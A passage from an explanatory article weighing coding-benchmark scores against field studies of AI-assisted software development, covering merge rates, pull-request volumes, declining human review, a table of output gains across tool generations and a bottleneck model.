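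The study also doesn't show that models are unable to write mergeable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a pull request after review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The sample is small, with four reviewers and one scaffold, and the newest model is from September 2025. The study doesn't show that the 55% share stayed the same in 2026. If it did, Claude Opus 5's score of 96.0% would correspond to a merge rate of about 53%.

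### A company that doubled its pull requests

Field studies measure what developers produce with the models in their daily work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

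Developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

AI use explains only part of the doubling. The team compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. By their preferred estimate, AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using the tools, and the rest built up with use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. Estimates of the average effect of starting ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

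The team describes the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, didn't become more common as a share of pull requests. But these figures are weak evidence of quality, because review had changed. Pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

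Getting a pull request merged in practice can be a much easier test than the one METR's maintainers applied. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. Human review hasn't declined everywhere, though. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations and found that people still reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines than before on both kinds.

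### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers at several stages, from lines of code to published releases. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was active on the same date a year earlier and never adopted it.

The table shows the increase in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for three generations of tools. A commit is a saved set of code changes.

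| Output | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer | Agents that work alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

The "180%" in reports of this study is the sum for commits. The last column applies to a developer who adopts all three generations. Agents that work alone have no figure for releases because they can't publish releases.

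Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as review. If the previous stage produces A times as much and the human work stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the one before it, and σ measures how easily extra input can replace human effort. The best fit to the autocomplete results is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, and for that increase the formula predicts 54% more files changed, close to the measured 51%. With these values, an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by at most 59%.

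The team calls the model highly stylised and fitted two parameters to only five results. Agents that work alongside the developer did much better at the middle stages than the formula predicts, probably because they help with that work directly. The bottleneck may therefore move as tools take over more of the later stages.

More releases haven't yet led to more use. Before 2025, 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month; in April 2026, about 100,000 did. But each month's new apps still received roughly the same total number of ratings in their first three months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are worse or whether users don't find them.

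### How much can these studies attribute to better models?

METR's study gives the most direct comparison of models because it ran all five on the same tasks with the same scaffold. But it measures whether a patch is acceptable, not how much work a developer gets done.

He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of new models from the effect of growing AI use but couldn't. Three major models came out while use was rising steeply across the company, and the logs don't record which model a developer used. As a check, the team tested for a jump after August 2025, when no new model had come out, and found an effect as large as for the real releases.

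Demirer and colleagues found some evidence that better models mattered. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits was stable for months, then rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. For autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model didn't change, the gain didn't grow with experience. They conclude that better models drove most of the later increase, whereas He and colleagues found that output rose with accumulated use.

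Neither result is conclusive. The Claude Code chart ends within weeks of the Opus 4.5 release, and autocomplete may require less learning than an agent. Developers also tend to adopt new tools when they are busy. When Demirer and colleagues applied their method to Docker, a tool without AI, they found a lasting 23% increase in commits. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, but it suggests that up to about a fifth of the 109% effect for agents could come from developers adopting them at busy times.

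### What issue benchmarks leave out

A benchmark task begins after someone has decided what the software should do, and SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro removed or clarified vague requests. In ordinary work, a developer often has to find out what users want, and may conclude that the request is a bad idea. Phasing out scikit-learn's `copy` setting was one such design decision, and SWE-bench tested only whether a model could match it.

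The task also ends once the tests have run, so it doesn't measure maintenance, such as whether someone can understand the patch or build on it a year later. The field studies measure this only slightly better. He and colleagues checked for bug fixes within 14 days of a merge and found no sign of a problem, but they say their measures miss defects and maintainability.

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are mostly short fixes. A project that lasts weeks requires dividing up the work, coordinating with other people and changing the plan when an early decision turns out badly. Newer benchmarks have larger tasks, but most still grade one finished answer to one request.

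### Overstated scores or slow adoption?

One explanation for the gap between scores and practical results is that the scores overstate what models can do. The maintainers' rejections directly support this, at least for models up to late 2025. An earlier METR trial also supports it. Experienced open-source developers in the trial worked more slowly with AI in early 2025, when the best models could already solve 40–52% of the Verified tasks. Michels and colleagues put the slowdown at 19%.

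The other explanation is that organisations need time to make use of capable models. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers needed about nine months of AI use to double their output, and reviewers couldn't keep up with the extra code. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer blames workflows designed before AI. A better model alone wouldn't give a team more reviewers or an app more users.

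Both explanations can be true, and how much each matters may depend on the age of the code. Michels and colleagues suggest that AI produces real gains on new code, but that these shrink or reverse on mature projects. No study in their review was designed to test this. The results from He and colleagues fit the idea. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure isn't statistically significant. The newer projects also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Still, SWE-bench tasks come from long-established projects, the kind of code where the company saw the least benefit.
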